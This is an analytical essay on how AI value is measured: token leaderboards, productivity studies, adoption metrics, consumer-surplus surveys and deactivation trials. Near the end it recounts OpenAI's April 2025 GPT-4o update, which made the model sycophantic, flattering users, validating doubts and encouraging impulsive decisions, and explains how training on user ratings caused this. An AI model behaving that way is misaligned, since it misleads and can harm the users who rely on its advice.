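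The practice became widely known in April, when The Information, a technology news site, described a leaderboard at Meta. An employee had built it and named it "Claudeonomics" after Anthropic's Claude models. It covered more than 85,000 employees and listed the top 250 users, with titles such as "Token Legend". Meta's staff had used 60.2 trillion tokens in 30 days. Engineers there told Orosz that the people at the top were producing throwaway work, and one said that careless AI-generated code seemed to have caused some outages. The leaderboard was gone a day after the report.

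Orosz also heard how people elsewhere inflated their numbers. A Microsoft engineer who feared being seen as someone who "uses too little AI" asked the AI questions that the documentation already answered and had it build throwaway prototypes. Salesforce showed its developers a minimum expected spend, which one week was $100 on Claude Code and $70 on Cursor. Many looked up what their colleagues were spending and aimed slightly above the average. If everyone does that, the average keeps rising even though nobody has more work to do.

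Uber's chief technology officer said in April that the company had used up its 2026 AI budget in about four months. (Tom's Hardware describes this as the budget for Claude Code alone.) In May, Uber's president and chief operating officer, Andrew Macdonald, said of the connection between heavier token use and useful features for customers, "That link is not there yet." His remark doesn't show that there was no link. Mint reports that he found the spending "harder to justify". Uber then capped spending at $1,500 a month per employee for each coding tool, according to WorkOS's *Nicholas Arcolano on why 10x the tokens buys only 2x the output* (2026).

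In May, the Financial Times reported that Amazon employees were running an internal AI agent on trivial tasks to climb a leaderboard called KiroRank. Amazon had told staff that token counts wouldn't affect their performance reviews, but several employees suspected that managers were watching the counts anyway, according to *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’* (Roytburg, 2026). Amazon closed the leaderboard that month. *Cognition CEO says tech companies got ‘carried away’ with token leaderboards* (Rogelberg, 2026) quotes Dave Treadwell, a senior vice-president, telling staff, "Please don't use AI just for the sake of using AI."

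In August, the news site 404 Media published a memo in which Jay Parikh, who runs Microsoft's CoreAI division, said the company was not optimizing for tokenmaxxing. Infobae's *Amazon le pidió a sus ingenieros que dejen de usar tanta IA* (2026) adds that since July every Microsoft division had had a token budget, employees had been able to see their own spending, and the default model had been a cheaper one.

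### Amazon's memo and Goodhart's law

Amazon circulated a memo among its engineers in September and published it on October 27. In the memo, *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*, Terkowitz (2026) says that Amazon should judge engineers by long-term outcomes, but concedes that these arrive late, are difficult to measure and are hard to separate from other trends. Some parts of Amazon had therefore measured token use, adoption of AI tools, and the number of code changes and reviews instead. Terkowitz calls these metrics "deeply flawed", mainly because they are "disconnected from what matters", and warns that using them as targets could raise costs and make the code more complex.

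But the memo keeps the metrics, which Terkowitz writes "correlate well with the outputs that matter." He expects this to continue for some time. *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing and tells engineers to use their judgment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) quotes a later passage that allows engineers and managers to use the metrics "with care and judgement" when thinking about careers and an organization's performance. Infobae finds it striking that Amazon declares the metric broken and then explains why it will keep using it.

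The two positions are easier to reconcile once one separates three different failures that people put under Goodhart's law.

People can game token counts by raising the number without doing the work, as with the Microsoft engineer's discarded prototypes. Gaming adds waste to the total and also makes differences between people less informative. Suppose each engineer's count is the sum of useful and wasted tokens, which are independent and normally distributed with the same standard deviation. An engineer whose count is 100 million above average will then, on average, be 50 million above average in useful tokens. If a leaderboard triples the standard deviation of wasted tokens, an engineer 100 million above average in total tokens will be only 10 million above average in useful tokens, on average.

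A weak correlation between token counts and output can also disappear when people are pushed to raise their counts, even if nobody cheats. While AI use is voluntary, the heaviest users may be people whose work suits it, so their high counts go with high output. If a manager then asks everyone to reach the same count, the others will use agents in good faith for jobs they could have done faster by hand, and token use will rise across the company without a matching rise in output.

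In other cases the metric was never linked to the goal, so it would have failed as a measure even if nobody had made it a target. Tokens used in good faith on a feature that customers ignore count the same as tokens used on one they love. Macdonald's doubts about Uber's customer features may be an example.

Each failure calls for a different response. Managers can catch gaming by checking what people used their tokens for, which was possible at Meta, where colleagues could view one another's prompts. To find out whether a weak correlation between the number and the goal has disappeared, a company has to measure it again after it starts pressuring people to raise the number. If the number was never linked to the goal, the company needs a different measure.

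On this reading, Terkowitz claims that token use and delivery are linked at present, but that the link wouldn't survive if Amazon made token use a target. The claim is coherent, but allowing the metrics to be considered in relation to careers is the weak point, because people gamed KiroRank even though Amazon had said that the counts wouldn't matter in reviews. The memo's more practical advice is safer. Under it, managers find out why people around the 10th percentile of AI use it so little, and check whether those around the 90th percentile are delivering correspondingly more. The memo describes a case where someone's work doesn't benefit from current tools as "a finding, not a failing". According to Business Today's *Amazon says using more AI does not make engineers more productive*, Amazon also tracks "feature velocity", which includes product launches and successful changes to live systems.

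### Tokens and delivered code

Two companies that sell software for managing engineering teams have compared AI use with delivered work. Jellyfish's *Is “tokenmaxxing” cost effective?* (2026) covers 12,000 developers at 200 companies in the first quarter of 2026. It counts merged pull requests, which are sets of code changes that a team has accepted into its shared code. The first three rows of the table are Jellyfish's figures, and the last adds a hypothetical $50,000 in pay per developer for the quarter.

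| | Lowest fifth by token spend | Highest fifth by token spend |
|---|---|---|
| Token spend in the quarter | about $3 | $1,822 |
| Merged pull requests | 11 | 23 |
| Token cost per pull request | $0.28 | $89.32 |
| Token cost plus assumed pay, per pull request | about $4,550 | about $2,250 |

Jellyfish concludes that heavy users deliver more but at a dramatically higher price per unit. That is true of token spending alone, but when engineers' pay is included, heavy users' pull requests cost about half as much as lighter users'. The extra 12 pull requests cost roughly $150 each in tokens, which would be cheap if each one saved an engineer a few hours. Diminishing returns are therefore not proof of waste, although this calculation favours heavy users only if the tokens caused the extra pull requests and those pull requests were worth having.

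In a subset of about 7,500 developers, those using the fewest tokens merged 0.77 pull requests a week and those using the most merged 2.15. The median developer used about 7 million tokens per pull request, while the top tenth used about 69 million. Developers who merge twice as many pull requests at ten times the tokens each use about twenty times as many tokens in total. Jellyfish's summary, which WorkOS repeats, understates this as nearly ten times the tokens for about twice the throughput, because the tenfold figure is per pull request.

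Jellyfish's August 2026 edition of *AI Engineering Trends* is much larger, covering 276,000 engineers at more than 1,300 companies, and again shows output rising with token use and levelling off among the heaviest users. Jellyfish sells a product for managing token costs, so a finding that heavy use is expensive helps its sales. Jellyfish states that the relationship is correlational, not causal.

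The *AI Engineering Report 2026* from Faros uses two years of data from 22,000 developers in more than 4,000 teams. It compares each organization's period of lowest AI adoption with its period of highest adoption, rather than comparing light and heavy users. In the high-adoption periods, developers completed 66% more epics (large pieces of planned work), finished 33.7% more tasks and merged 16.2% more pull requests. Bugs per developer also rose by 54%, and the median time changes spent in review rose by 441.5%.

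These figures are about adoption, so they can't show what an extra million tokens produces. Some are also hard to reconcile. Faros reports that monthly incidents, such as outages, rose by 57.9% and that incidents per pull request rose by 242.7%. Both can be true of one group of companies only if pull requests fell by more than half. Since each developer was merging 16.2% more, the workforce would have had to shrink by about 60%. More likely, each figure is an average over a different set of organizations, in which case combining them would be misleading. Faros also has a commercial interest in the report's account of rising risks, because it introduced a "Token Engineering" platform in September 2026.

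### Why the correlation doesn't show that tokens cause output

Suppose AI tools have no effect on output at a company where engineers who build web pages merge 20 small pull requests a quarter and engineers who maintain servers merge 10 larger ones. The web engineers also use far more tokens, because agents are easier to use for their kind of work. A chart of this company would show heavy users merging twice as many pull requests, even though taking away everyone's tokens would not change how many either group merged.

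The type of work is a plausible confounder. Nicholas Arcolano, Jellyfish's head of research, told WorkOS that agents perform very differently on infrastructure work than on front-end design. Causation can also run from output to tokens, because people with more tasks have more occasions to use an agent. Counting output in pull requests can also create a correlation. In Jellyfish's August data, autonomous agents accounted for 48% of pull requests at the companies furthest along in adopting them. If an agent splits a job into five pull requests, the token count and the pull request count both rise, even if a person would have delivered the same job in one.

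The bias could also go the other way if managers give the hardest problems to the people who are best with AI. Those people would merge fewer pull requests than they would have on ordinary work, so the chart would understate what their tokens achieved.

Comparing each organization with itself, as Faros does, controls for fixed differences between companies, such as the quality of their engineers, but not for changes over time, such as hiring, layoffs and access to better models.

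A company could learn more about whether tokens increase output by assigning token budgets to teams at random. Uber's cap may allow a rougher version of this test, since engineers who had been spending more than $1,500 a month on a tool had to cut back or switch tools, while those who spent less didn't. A fall in the heavy spenders' deliveries relative to everyone else's would be better evidence that tokens mattered than any ranking of engineers by token use.

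### Company-wide totals

A company's total token count is even less informative than one person's. Meta's 60.2 trillion tokens come to about 700 million per employee, roughly 14 times what the median developer in the Jellyfish data used in a month. But that average is a poor guide to what a typical employee used. Faros' *Tokenmaxxing* reports that Meta's top user accounted for 281 billion tokens, as much as about 5,500 of Jellyfish's median developers. That is more than 100,000 tokens a second, day and night, for 30 days, which would require a large number of agents running at once.

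The total number of tokens doesn't determine their cost. Orosz estimated that Meta's tokens would have cost $900 million at Anthropic's public prices, or about $15 per million, and that discounts might reduce this to more than $100 million. Jellyfish, also using public Claude prices, estimated that its median developer's 51 million tokens cost about $52, or roughly $1 per million, rising to about $1.80 per million for developers at the 90th percentile. At those rates, Meta's tokens would have cost between $60 million and $110 million before any discount. Much of the gap between the Orosz and Jellyfish rates probably comes from assumptions about how many tokens were cached.

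Some AI providers, including Google, publish the total number of tokens their services process in a month. This total is the number of users multiplied by the average number of tasks per user and tokens per task. If a provider gains 20% more users, each user brings 25% more tasks, and new models that reason at length use four times as many tokens per task, the total grows sixfold while the number of tasks grows by half. A search engine can also add to its total by generating a summary above the results for someone who only wanted a link. The totals are useful for planning data centres and electricity supply, because processing a token uses hardware and power whether or not it helps anyone. Judging the value of the work also requires at least the number of tasks and some record of how they turned out.

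### The case for counting tokens

Defenders of token counting usually admit that the measure is crude. Sonya Huang, a partner at the investment firm Sequoia Capital, said that "we should all be tokenmaxxing", according to Infobae, which reported the remark in Spanish. She called the metric imperfect but defended it as a way to make a game of adopting AI. May Habib, who runs the AI company Writer, said it was fine that people can manipulate the count and that some of the use is worthless.

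Mint reports that in March 2026 Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, said he would be "deeply alarmed" if a developer on a salary of $500,000 didn't spend at least $250,000 a year on tokens. If the developer's work is worth the salary, a 50% increase in output would cover the cost of the tokens. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, claimed a far larger gain, according to Roytburg. He said his best engineer was spending the equivalent of his salary on tokens and was "5x to 10x more productive".

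The arithmetic works if the gains are real. Bosworth, an executive, gives one example, the engineer he considers his best. The top fifth of users in Jellyfish's study spent about $7,300 a year, and output was already levelling off among the heaviest users. Huang's $250,000 is more than thirty times that amount, far outside the range the study covers. His company, Nvidia, also sells the chips that much of this computing runs on. Arcolano told WorkOS that only about 0.5% of the developers Jellyfish tracks spend as much as their salary on tokens. He still defends such spending in principle, because he thinks companies should compare it with the cost of people, not the price of software. He also says many companies struggle to use even a doubling in output because the rest of the organization can't keep up.

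Huang's alarm at a low token count is better justified than admiration for a high one. Nobody can run several coding agents all day without using a lot of tokens, so a very low count shows that a developer isn't working that way. Arcolano makes the same point when he calls token use a pulse check that soon stops being informative. But a low count doesn't show that every developer should be working that way, and Amazon's memo rejects that premise for engineers who can explain why the tools don't yet help them.

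Scott Wu runs Cognition, which sells a coding agent called Devin. He told a podcast that tokenmaxxing is "directionally correct" but that some companies got carried away. Rogelberg quotes him suggesting that they rank people by output instead. Wu argues that the computing is clearly worth its price if engineers can ship three times as much. Ranking people by output would remove the reward for waste, but people can inflate a count of shipped code too.

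The remaining defence of token counts is that high consumption is an early sign of experimentation. *Finding balance in the era of tokenmaxxing* (Conaway, 2026), written for DORA, Google's research programme on software delivery, presents this defence but concludes that the drawbacks largely outweigh the benefits. About 30% of developers in DORA's research trust AI output only a little or not at all. A leaderboard of token use gives them a low-stakes reason to try AI, and it helps managers find heavy users who may have methods worth teaching. Gil Luria, an analyst at the brokerage D.A. Davidson who was otherwise critical of Amazon, told Roytburg that most people won't change how they work without an incentive.

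Counting tokens to encourage experimentation makes sense only if the count measures experimentation and the experimentation teaches people something. Total tokens are a poor measure of experimentation, since one person at Meta could outweigh thousands of ordinary users. The number of people who have tried an agent on a real task would be a better measure and harder to inflate. The Microsoft engineer who asked the AI for answers that were already in the documentation used plenty of tokens but probably learned little.

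Shopify has the best case for the early-sign argument. Its head of engineering, Farhan Thawar, told Orosz that he personally looks into what the biggest spenders are doing. An automatic cut-off for sudden jumps in spending has caught runaway agents and exposed bugs in the company's own systems. Shopify has also found that the people with the highest cost per token are often doing the most interesting work, which a plain token count would not show. It has since renamed its leaderboard a "usage dashboard" because it didn't want people competing to reach the top. The evidence is the company's own account, and nobody has compared Shopify with a similar firm that had no dashboard.

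## Users, engagement and revenue as evidence of value

User counts and revenue are usually better evidence of value than token counts, because a person has to decide to open a tool, return to it or pay for it. How much better depends on what a company counts as a user and why people made those decisions.

### What counts as a user

An active user is anyone who used a product at least once in a set period. Whoever publishes the number chooses the period and decides what counts as use. Microsoft gives customers of Copilot, an AI assistant built into Word, Outlook, Teams and its other office programs, a dashboard of how their staff use it. The dashboard counts an employee as active after one intentional action in 28 days, such as sending a prompt. Heather Poulsen (2024), a community manager on Microsoft's forum, told a customer that opening the Copilot pane in Word isn't enough.

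An organization can have a monthly active-user rate of nearly 100% while many of its staff use Copilot only occasionally. ACORD's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Usage Update* shows that 92 of the 93 people with Copilot at the insurance standards body, or 98.9%, were active users in one month. But 23 of them used it on five days or fewer, and only 2 used it on more than 20 days.

Microsoft also has a stricter measure, described in *AI adoption category in Adoption Score*, which gives an organization the full 100 points only if its licensed staff use Copilot on an average of 12 days in 28. ACORD scored 70. The 99%, 70 out of 100 and 2% are all figures for the same staff in about the same month. Microsoft chose the 12-day threshold because people who reach it are very likely to become long-term users, so reaching it predicts further use rather than benefit.

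A session is one continuous stretch of use, and software usually ends it after some idle time. A doctor who drafts half a letter, sees a patient for 40 minutes and then finishes the letter has two sessions if the idle limit is 30 minutes, but one if it is an hour. Longer sessions aren't necessarily better. *Adoption Telemetry* points out that people who rely on a tool for complex work send a lot of messages, and so do people who can't get it to do what they want.

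Retention is the share of a group of users who are still using a product later. Microsoft's dashboard counts "returning users", who took at least one action in each of two consecutive periods, so a person who sends two prompts almost eight weeks apart can qualify. Retention also depends on who is in the starting group. The founder of Slack, a workplace messaging company, said that 93% of teams that had exchanged 2,000 messages were still active. That figure excludes teams that quit earlier, which presumably included those that disliked Slack.

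Revenue run rate is a recent month's revenue multiplied by 12, or a recent quarter's multiplied by four. It assumes that revenue will stay at that level, and for a fast-growing company it can be far above what customers have paid. A company that earns $1 million in January and grows by 15% a month will end December with a run rate of about $56 million, but will have earned about $29 million over the year. If the company bills by the token, its run rate also includes whatever customers spent on failed attempts.

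Microsoft's dashboard also estimates the value of Copilot use. It multiplies the number of actions by factors from Microsoft's own research on Copilot users to get "Copilot assisted hours", then multiplies those hours by $72, a default hourly wage based on US labour statistics, to get "Copilot assisted value". If the factors are right on average and a customer's staff resemble the people Microsoft studied, the total may be roughly right. But nobody timed the customer's staff, so a summary that saved someone ten minutes adds as much to the total as one that the reader had to redo. In an earlier version of its guidance, Microsoft noted that its count of actions per user covered only the prompt, not whether the person went on to use the text. Microsoft calls assisted hours a general estimate, and has disclosed software faults that made the dashboard undercount them for parts of 2025 and early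 2026, so some customers may have seen a false decline.

### Wide but shallow use

Many people who count as AI users barely use it. *Adoption Telemetry* cites two findings from ActivTrak, which sells software for monitoring how employees work. In one, 57% of AI users spent less than 1% of their working hours in AI tools. In the other, which covered more than 120,000 workers, 82% of AI users kept using AI from one quarter to the next, but only about 2% had made it a consistent part of their work.

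These figures show that an AI tool can have high retention while changing little about how people work. Light users may still have benefited. One per cent of a 40-hour week is 24 minutes, and a doctor who gets several decent drafts in that time may be doing better than a colleague who spends hours prompting a tool to get one.

Damon Young's *Adoption Telemetry* proposes measuring depth of adoption in five stages: Notice, Attempt, Navigate, Transform and Embed. Each has a rule that software can apply to ordinary usage logs. For instance, a person reaches Navigate after using the tool in three separate weeks. Transform requires at least six active weeks, 12 or more turns in at least 60% of sessions, and success in at least 55% of tasks.

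Young tested the rules on six simulated workforces of 167 people each, one healthy and five with a built-in problem, and his software diagnosed all six correctly. In the healthy workforce and one of the others, at least 98% of people became regular users, so the two would have looked about the same on a chart of active users. But a quarter of the healthy workforce reached the two deepest stages, while nobody in the other did.

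Young says this shows that the stages are computable but not that they are valid. He designed the simulated problems and the thresholds together, so the test shows only that his rules can separate the problems he built them to separate. Nobody has checked whether real people who reach the Embed stage work differently or better. Young would test this by classifying real teams, then checking independently whether their work had changed and whether his recommended remedies fix the problems they target. He also warns that his method, like any count of active users, can make success look like failure. If a team hands a job to an agent that runs on a schedule, its members open the tool less often, just as they would if they had given up on it.

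### The argument from choice

People who use a tool every week know things about it that usage metrics don't record. Economists rely on this when they infer what people want from what they choose, an approach called revealed preference. For heavy use of an AI tool to be evidence of its value, people must choose it freely, be able to judge the results and be able to switch to an alternative. The strongest version of the argument also assumes that users bear the costs themselves and that their use harms nobody else. If all five conditions hold and people keep using the tool, its benefits exceed its costs.

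The argument that users, engagement and revenue show value has an advantage over most evaluations, because no outsider has to decide what counts as a benefit. But its premises are false in fairly common situations.

| Premise | Compulsory tool at work | Free chatbot | Errors that surface late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free choice | Fails, because the employer chose | Mostly holds | Holds if use is voluntary |
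| Can judge the result | Often holds, since staff know their jobs | Holds for a recipe, often not for a diagnosis | Fails until the error appears |
| Bear the cost | Fails for money, holds for time | Holds only for time and attention | Fails if somebody else has to deal with the error |
| Can compare and switch | Fails if the employer approves only one tool | Holds, since switching takes minutes | Partly fails, because rival tools hide their errors too |
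| Harm nobody else | Depends on who receives the work | Depends on the use | Often fails |

People have the least choice about using AI at work. Microsoft's *The New Benchmark for AI Progress* (2026) gives more than 30 million paid Copilot seats as an adoption figure, but employers, rather than the employees using Copilot, decided to pay for those seats. Microsoft also lets administrators message licensed employees who haven't used particular Copilot features in the past 28 days, so some later use is a response to an employer's reminder.

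An employer's decision to renew its licences for an AI system is evidence of value. If a hospital renews after a year of checking letters written with the system and timing its doctors, the renewal is good evidence. If its managers mostly looked at the vendor's estimate of assisted value, the renewal adds little to the vendor's own claims.

AI use can harm other people even when every user is well informed and pays the full price. Suppose job applicants use AI to send 200 applications each instead of 20. Each applicant has good reason to do this because the others are doing it, and all of them would pay to keep the tool. Usage and revenue would be high, but there would be no more jobs than before, and recruiters would have ten times as many applications to read.

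### What people would accept to give it up

Using a free product shows only that it was worth a little time. Revenue leaves out what free users gain and any amount paying customers would have paid above the price. Economists call these gains consumer surplus, and one way to estimate it is to ask people how much money they would want to go without the product. *Using Massive Online Choice Experiments to Measure Changes in Well-being* (Brynjolfsson, Eggers and Collis, 2018) explored doing this online on a large scale for digital goods.

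Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, applied the method to AI. In March 2026 they asked about 1,900 American users whether they would give up all AI tools for a month in return for a payment. Each person was offered one of seven amounts between $1 and $500, chosen at random. They then fitted a curve in which the chance of accepting an offer of *p* dollars is Λ(α + β ln *p*), where Λ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Half of users accept when α + β ln *p* is zero, so the median valuation is e^(−α/β). Someone who values the tools at $50 would refuse any offer below $50, so the mean valuation is the area under the curve showing the share of users who refuse at each price. They calculated this area from $0 to $500, which counts any valuation above $500 as $500.

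Users required a mean of $124.50 to give up every chatbot for a month, but the median was only $11.40, and 12% turned down even $500. Multiplying the mean by 12 months and 115 million users gives a consumer surplus of $172 billion a year, far more than the roughly $14 billion in worldwide consumer revenue that the researchers cite for 2025. Defenders of AI have a good point that revenue can badly understate what a mostly free product is worth to its users.

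The total depends heavily on a few people, though. If every user had the median user's valuation, the total would be about $16 billion. The mean is the right figure for a total because it includes large gains, but only about 270 respondents saw each offer, so the 12% who refused $500 were probably around 30 people. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* puts the surplus at $183 billion in July 2026. All the growth since March came from additional users, because individual valuations fell slightly.

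The offers were also hypothetical, and people may answer differently when they won't have to follow through. *Measuring Social Media Network Effects* (2025) made some offers real. Its respondents marked which amounts on a list they would accept to deactivate Instagram for a month. The researchers randomly selected one respondent in 150 and one amount from that person's list, and paid it if the person had accepted that amount and deactivated Instagram for the month. Exaggerating doesn't raise the payment under this design, and someone who would take $50 but claims to want $100 loses the chance to receive $50.

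Even real payments don't test whether users can judge the results or whether their use harms other people. If a doctor doesn't know that her letters contain wrong doses, the price she asks for giving up the assistant will reflect the time it saves her. Brynjolfsson and colleagues say their estimate isn't a full account of welfare because it leaves out effects on other people and possible harms such as addiction or a loss of expertise.

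### Costs that users may not notice

Researchers can look for such harms by paying people to stop using AI assistants and measuring what changes. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026), Zhao, Wang and colleagues recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, most of them mainly for productivity. They randomly assigned participants to go without AI assistants for two weeks or, in the control group, for one day. Software on participants' computers blocked more than thirty assistants.

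Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group than in the control group, a small effect that would move an average person from the 50th to about the 46th percentile. The two-week group also reported more contact with people in person. Among the 442 people who answered a follow-up survey two weeks after the experiment ended, there was still a difference in loneliness of 0.16 standard deviations. There was no significant effect on mood or wider measures of well-being.

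If participants had never connected ChatGPT with loneliness, they couldn't have considered that drawback when deciding to use it. Some said they had started asking friends and colleagues questions they would normally have asked a chatbot. But everyone knew which group they were in, and people who expect a break from AI to do them good may report that it did. Zhao and colleagues also enrolled only people willing to take the break for $40 a week, so the sample probably left out many of those who value AI most.

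The groups didn't differ significantly in how long they worked. This doesn't show that AI saves no time, because the study recorded hours and not what people got done in them. The follow-up also gives a reason to use telemetry. People in the two-week group reported using AI less than the control group did, but the ChatGPT records that some of them shared showed no significant difference.

Learning is the clearest case of a harm that appears late. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues reported in 2025, in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, that students did better while they had an AI tool but worse on a later exam. A student deciding whether to keep using the tool would see the better work immediately, but would see the exam result only when it was too late to study differently. Anyone judging the tool by its usage metrics would have concluded that these students were satisfied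 with it.

How much this matters depends on what the tool is for. Someone who will always have the tool and only needs the finished work may reasonably not care how well they would do on an exam without it. A school cares a great deal, because it assigns homework to help students learn.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days, although test users had liked it. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that it told people what they wanted to hear. It flattered them, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened.

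OpenAI trains its models partly by scoring their answers with several reward signals and adjusting the models towards answers that score well. For this update it added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. It also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user ratings in particular tend to favour agreeable answers.

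Before the release, the model did well on OpenAI's offline evaluations (fixed sets of test questions), including those on behaviour. OpenAI also ran A/B tests, which give a small share of users the new version and compare their ratings, preferences and usage with everyone else's. Those users seemed to like it. But some of the expert testers, who talk to each new model before launch, said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. None of them named sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about tone. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time but had no test for it among its release checks.

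OpenAI relied on the users' response and later called that decision "the wrong call". It began the rollout on Thursday, April 24, and finished it the next day. By Sunday, early usage and feedback had made the problem clear, and that night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its first public statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

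Because it was a controlled comparison, OpenAI's A/B test gave a good estimate of what users would have done without the update, which most usage figures don't provide. But the test compared ratings and usage, which measure whether people like the answers, and people often like being agreed with. The ratings also weren't an independent check, because OpenAI had just trained the model on the same kind of rating. Optimizing for a measure can make it less reliable, an effect known as Goodhart's law.

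One case can't show that expert intuition is more reliable than data. OpenAI doesn't say how often its testers had felt that something was off about an update that turned out fine. The small test missed the problem, but user data and feedback from the two days after the full release helped to reveal it.

OpenAI committed to treating personality, reliability, deception and hallucination (confidently stating false things) as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests look good. It began adding sycophancy tests to its release checks and planned an optional trial phase for some models, in which volunteers would give direct feedback. It also promised to give hands-on testing more weight and to announce even subtle updates, along with their known limitations. It acknowledged that people had started using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, a use it hadn't focused on before. User satisfaction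 is a particularly weak sign that such advice is good.

### Adoption, profit and the 95% figure

Companies should be better able than individuals to judge value because they keep accounts. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports the consulting firm McKinsey's survey of organizations in May and June 2026, which drew 1,719 responses from 97 countries, according to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*. Among organizations with revenue above $1 billion, the share scaling up AI agents rose from 27% to 40% in a year. The share of respondents who attributed any effect on earnings before interest and taxes to AI stayed at 37%.

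The 40% covers only large organizations and the 37% covers organizations of all sizes, so together they are weak evidence that companies are buying more and more of something that doesn't pay. Among smaller organizations, the share scaling agents stayed at 22%. A fairer comparison uses all organizations that have adopted AI, where the share scaling it in any form rose from 38% to 44%. That increase is modest, and companies that have only just expanded their use may not have seen the results in their accounts yet.

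A yes-or-no question about profit can also miss growing effects at companies that had already answered yes. The survey gives some reason to doubt that this happened on a large scale, because the share of respondents who credited AI with at least 5% of EBIT and called its impact significant also stayed flat, at about 6%.

Eighty per cent of respondents said that AI had improved their own productivity. Profits could still be flat if the time people save is too small or too scattered to cut costs or raise sales. Respondents may also overestimate the savings, as software developers have done when researchers timed them. The flat 37% for profit is likewise evidence of what managers believe, because executives who attribute profit to AI, or decline to, rarely compare their company with an equivalent one that went without it.

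Critics of AI often cite the claim that 95% of corporate AI pilots fail, which comes from a 2025 report by MIT's NANDA initiative. According to *Adoption Telemetry*, the report drew on executive interviews, employee surveys and 300 public deployments, and found that 95% of generative-AI pilots had no measurable effect on profit and loss. Young cites the figure only as a rough indication, and warns that the report was preliminary and that accounts of its method disagree about the numbers involved.

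A pilot with "no measurable impact" has not necessarily failed, though the finding came to be described as "failure". If a company with 10,000 employees gives an assistant to 50 of them and each gets 10% more done, it gains the equivalent of five extra people, or 0.05% of its workforce. That may well be worth the price, but it would be too small to find in the profit-and-loss statement. Publicly known deployments also aren't a random sample of pilots. Companies like to announce successes and journalists like to write about failures, so it's hard to say which way the sample is biased.

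The 95% and the 37% may not conflict. If each pilot had an independent 5% chance of a visible effect on profit, and each company ran nine pilots, then 1 − 0.95^9, or 37%, of companies would have at least one success. The actual number of pilots per company is unknown, and the match depends on choosing nine, but the example shows that a respectable share of companies can benefit even when most pilots fail. Trying many cheap ideas and keeping the few that work is a normal way to develop anything.

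Young also cites an S&P Global Market Intelligence finding that the share of companies abandoning most of their AI initiatives rose from 17% to 42% in one year. This is better evidence against AI than a missing effect on profits, because abandoning a project is a choice, and choices are evidence against a tool's value as well as for it. The inference depends on the same premises, though. A company may drop a project because the tool didn't help, but also because the manager who championed it left, the budget ran out, or a better AI tool came along.

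## Counting what AI systems produce

Revenue and user numbers show that people wanted something from an AI system. A count of letters, code changes, proofs or materials shows that something now exists for them to use. But a published total can count artifacts at any of four stages, and totals are usually much smaller at later stages.

At the hospital, the assistant generates a letter, and a doctor accepts it by signing it. The family doctor uses the letter to adjust the patient's medicines. It is still in use a year later if the next doctor to see the patient relies on its list of medicines. Software goes through the same stages. An agent writes a change, a team merges it, people run the product that contains it, and a year later nobody has had to remove or rewrite it.

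The totals shrink because people can discard an output at every stage, and because deciding whether to keep it takes time. Suppose a letter used to take a doctor 40 minutes, 30 to write and 10 to check against the patient's file. Even if an AI assistant writes the letter instantly, she can finish at most four times as many an hour, because she still has to check each one. If checking a text she didn't write takes her 20 minutes, she can finish only twice as many.

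If a hospital has more draft letters than its doctors can check, it can leave some unread, give the doctors more time, or let them sign without reading. If they sign without reading, the number of accepted letters keeps rising, but a signature becomes weaker evidence that a doctor has read the letter.

### From lines of code to downloads

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main site for storing and sharing code. They studied three kinds of tools: autocomplete, which suggests code as a person types; agents that write code alongside the developer; and agents that work on a task alone. They matched each developer who adopted a tool with one who had been similarly active exactly a year earlier, when fewer people had such tools, and compared how the two developers' weekly output changed. The figures below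 are for weeks 21 to 30 after adoption, when the initial experimenting had passed.

| Weekly output | Autocomplete | Agents alongside the developer | Agents working alone | All three together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% | +658% | 17.3 times |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% | 1.5 times |
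| Releases | +10% | +20% | no estimate | 1.3 times |

The widely quoted 180% rise in coding activity is the 2.8 in the commits row. It is the sum of three separate estimates. The autocomplete estimate comes from people who subscribed in 2022, and the agent estimates come from people who adopted in 2025. The 180% also isn't quite comparable with the 30% rise in releases. Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity* notes that the researchers calculated no release effect for agents that work alone, because those agents can't publish software. Excluding those agents, commits rose by about 140%, still far more than the 30% rise in releases.

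The percentages are averages over people, so small contributors count as much as large ones. If one developer goes from 1 commit a week to 2 and another from 100 to 110, the average gain is 55%, but their combined commits rise by 11%. In the study, agents working alongside the developer raised commits by 217% among the least active quarter of developers and by 62% among the most active quarter.

Developers also tend to adopt a new tool at the start of a busy period, which would make any tool look effective. To gauge this bias, Demirer and colleagues ran the same analysis on two products without AI. Commits rose sharply at first for both, but the lasting effect was about zero for a paid GitHub subscription and 23% for Docker, a tool for packaging software. Even if the whole 23% were bias, most of the 109% would remain.

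The release figure is weaker than the commit figure. The method compares people with their own past, so it excludes anyone who released nothing in the weeks before adoption, which was most of the sample. The result therefore omits developers who published their first program because of AI. Among users of agents that work alongside the developer, those using Claude Code released 29% more, while the estimates for GitHub's agent and OpenAI's Codex were close to zero. Thirty weeks is also a short time to finish and publish software.

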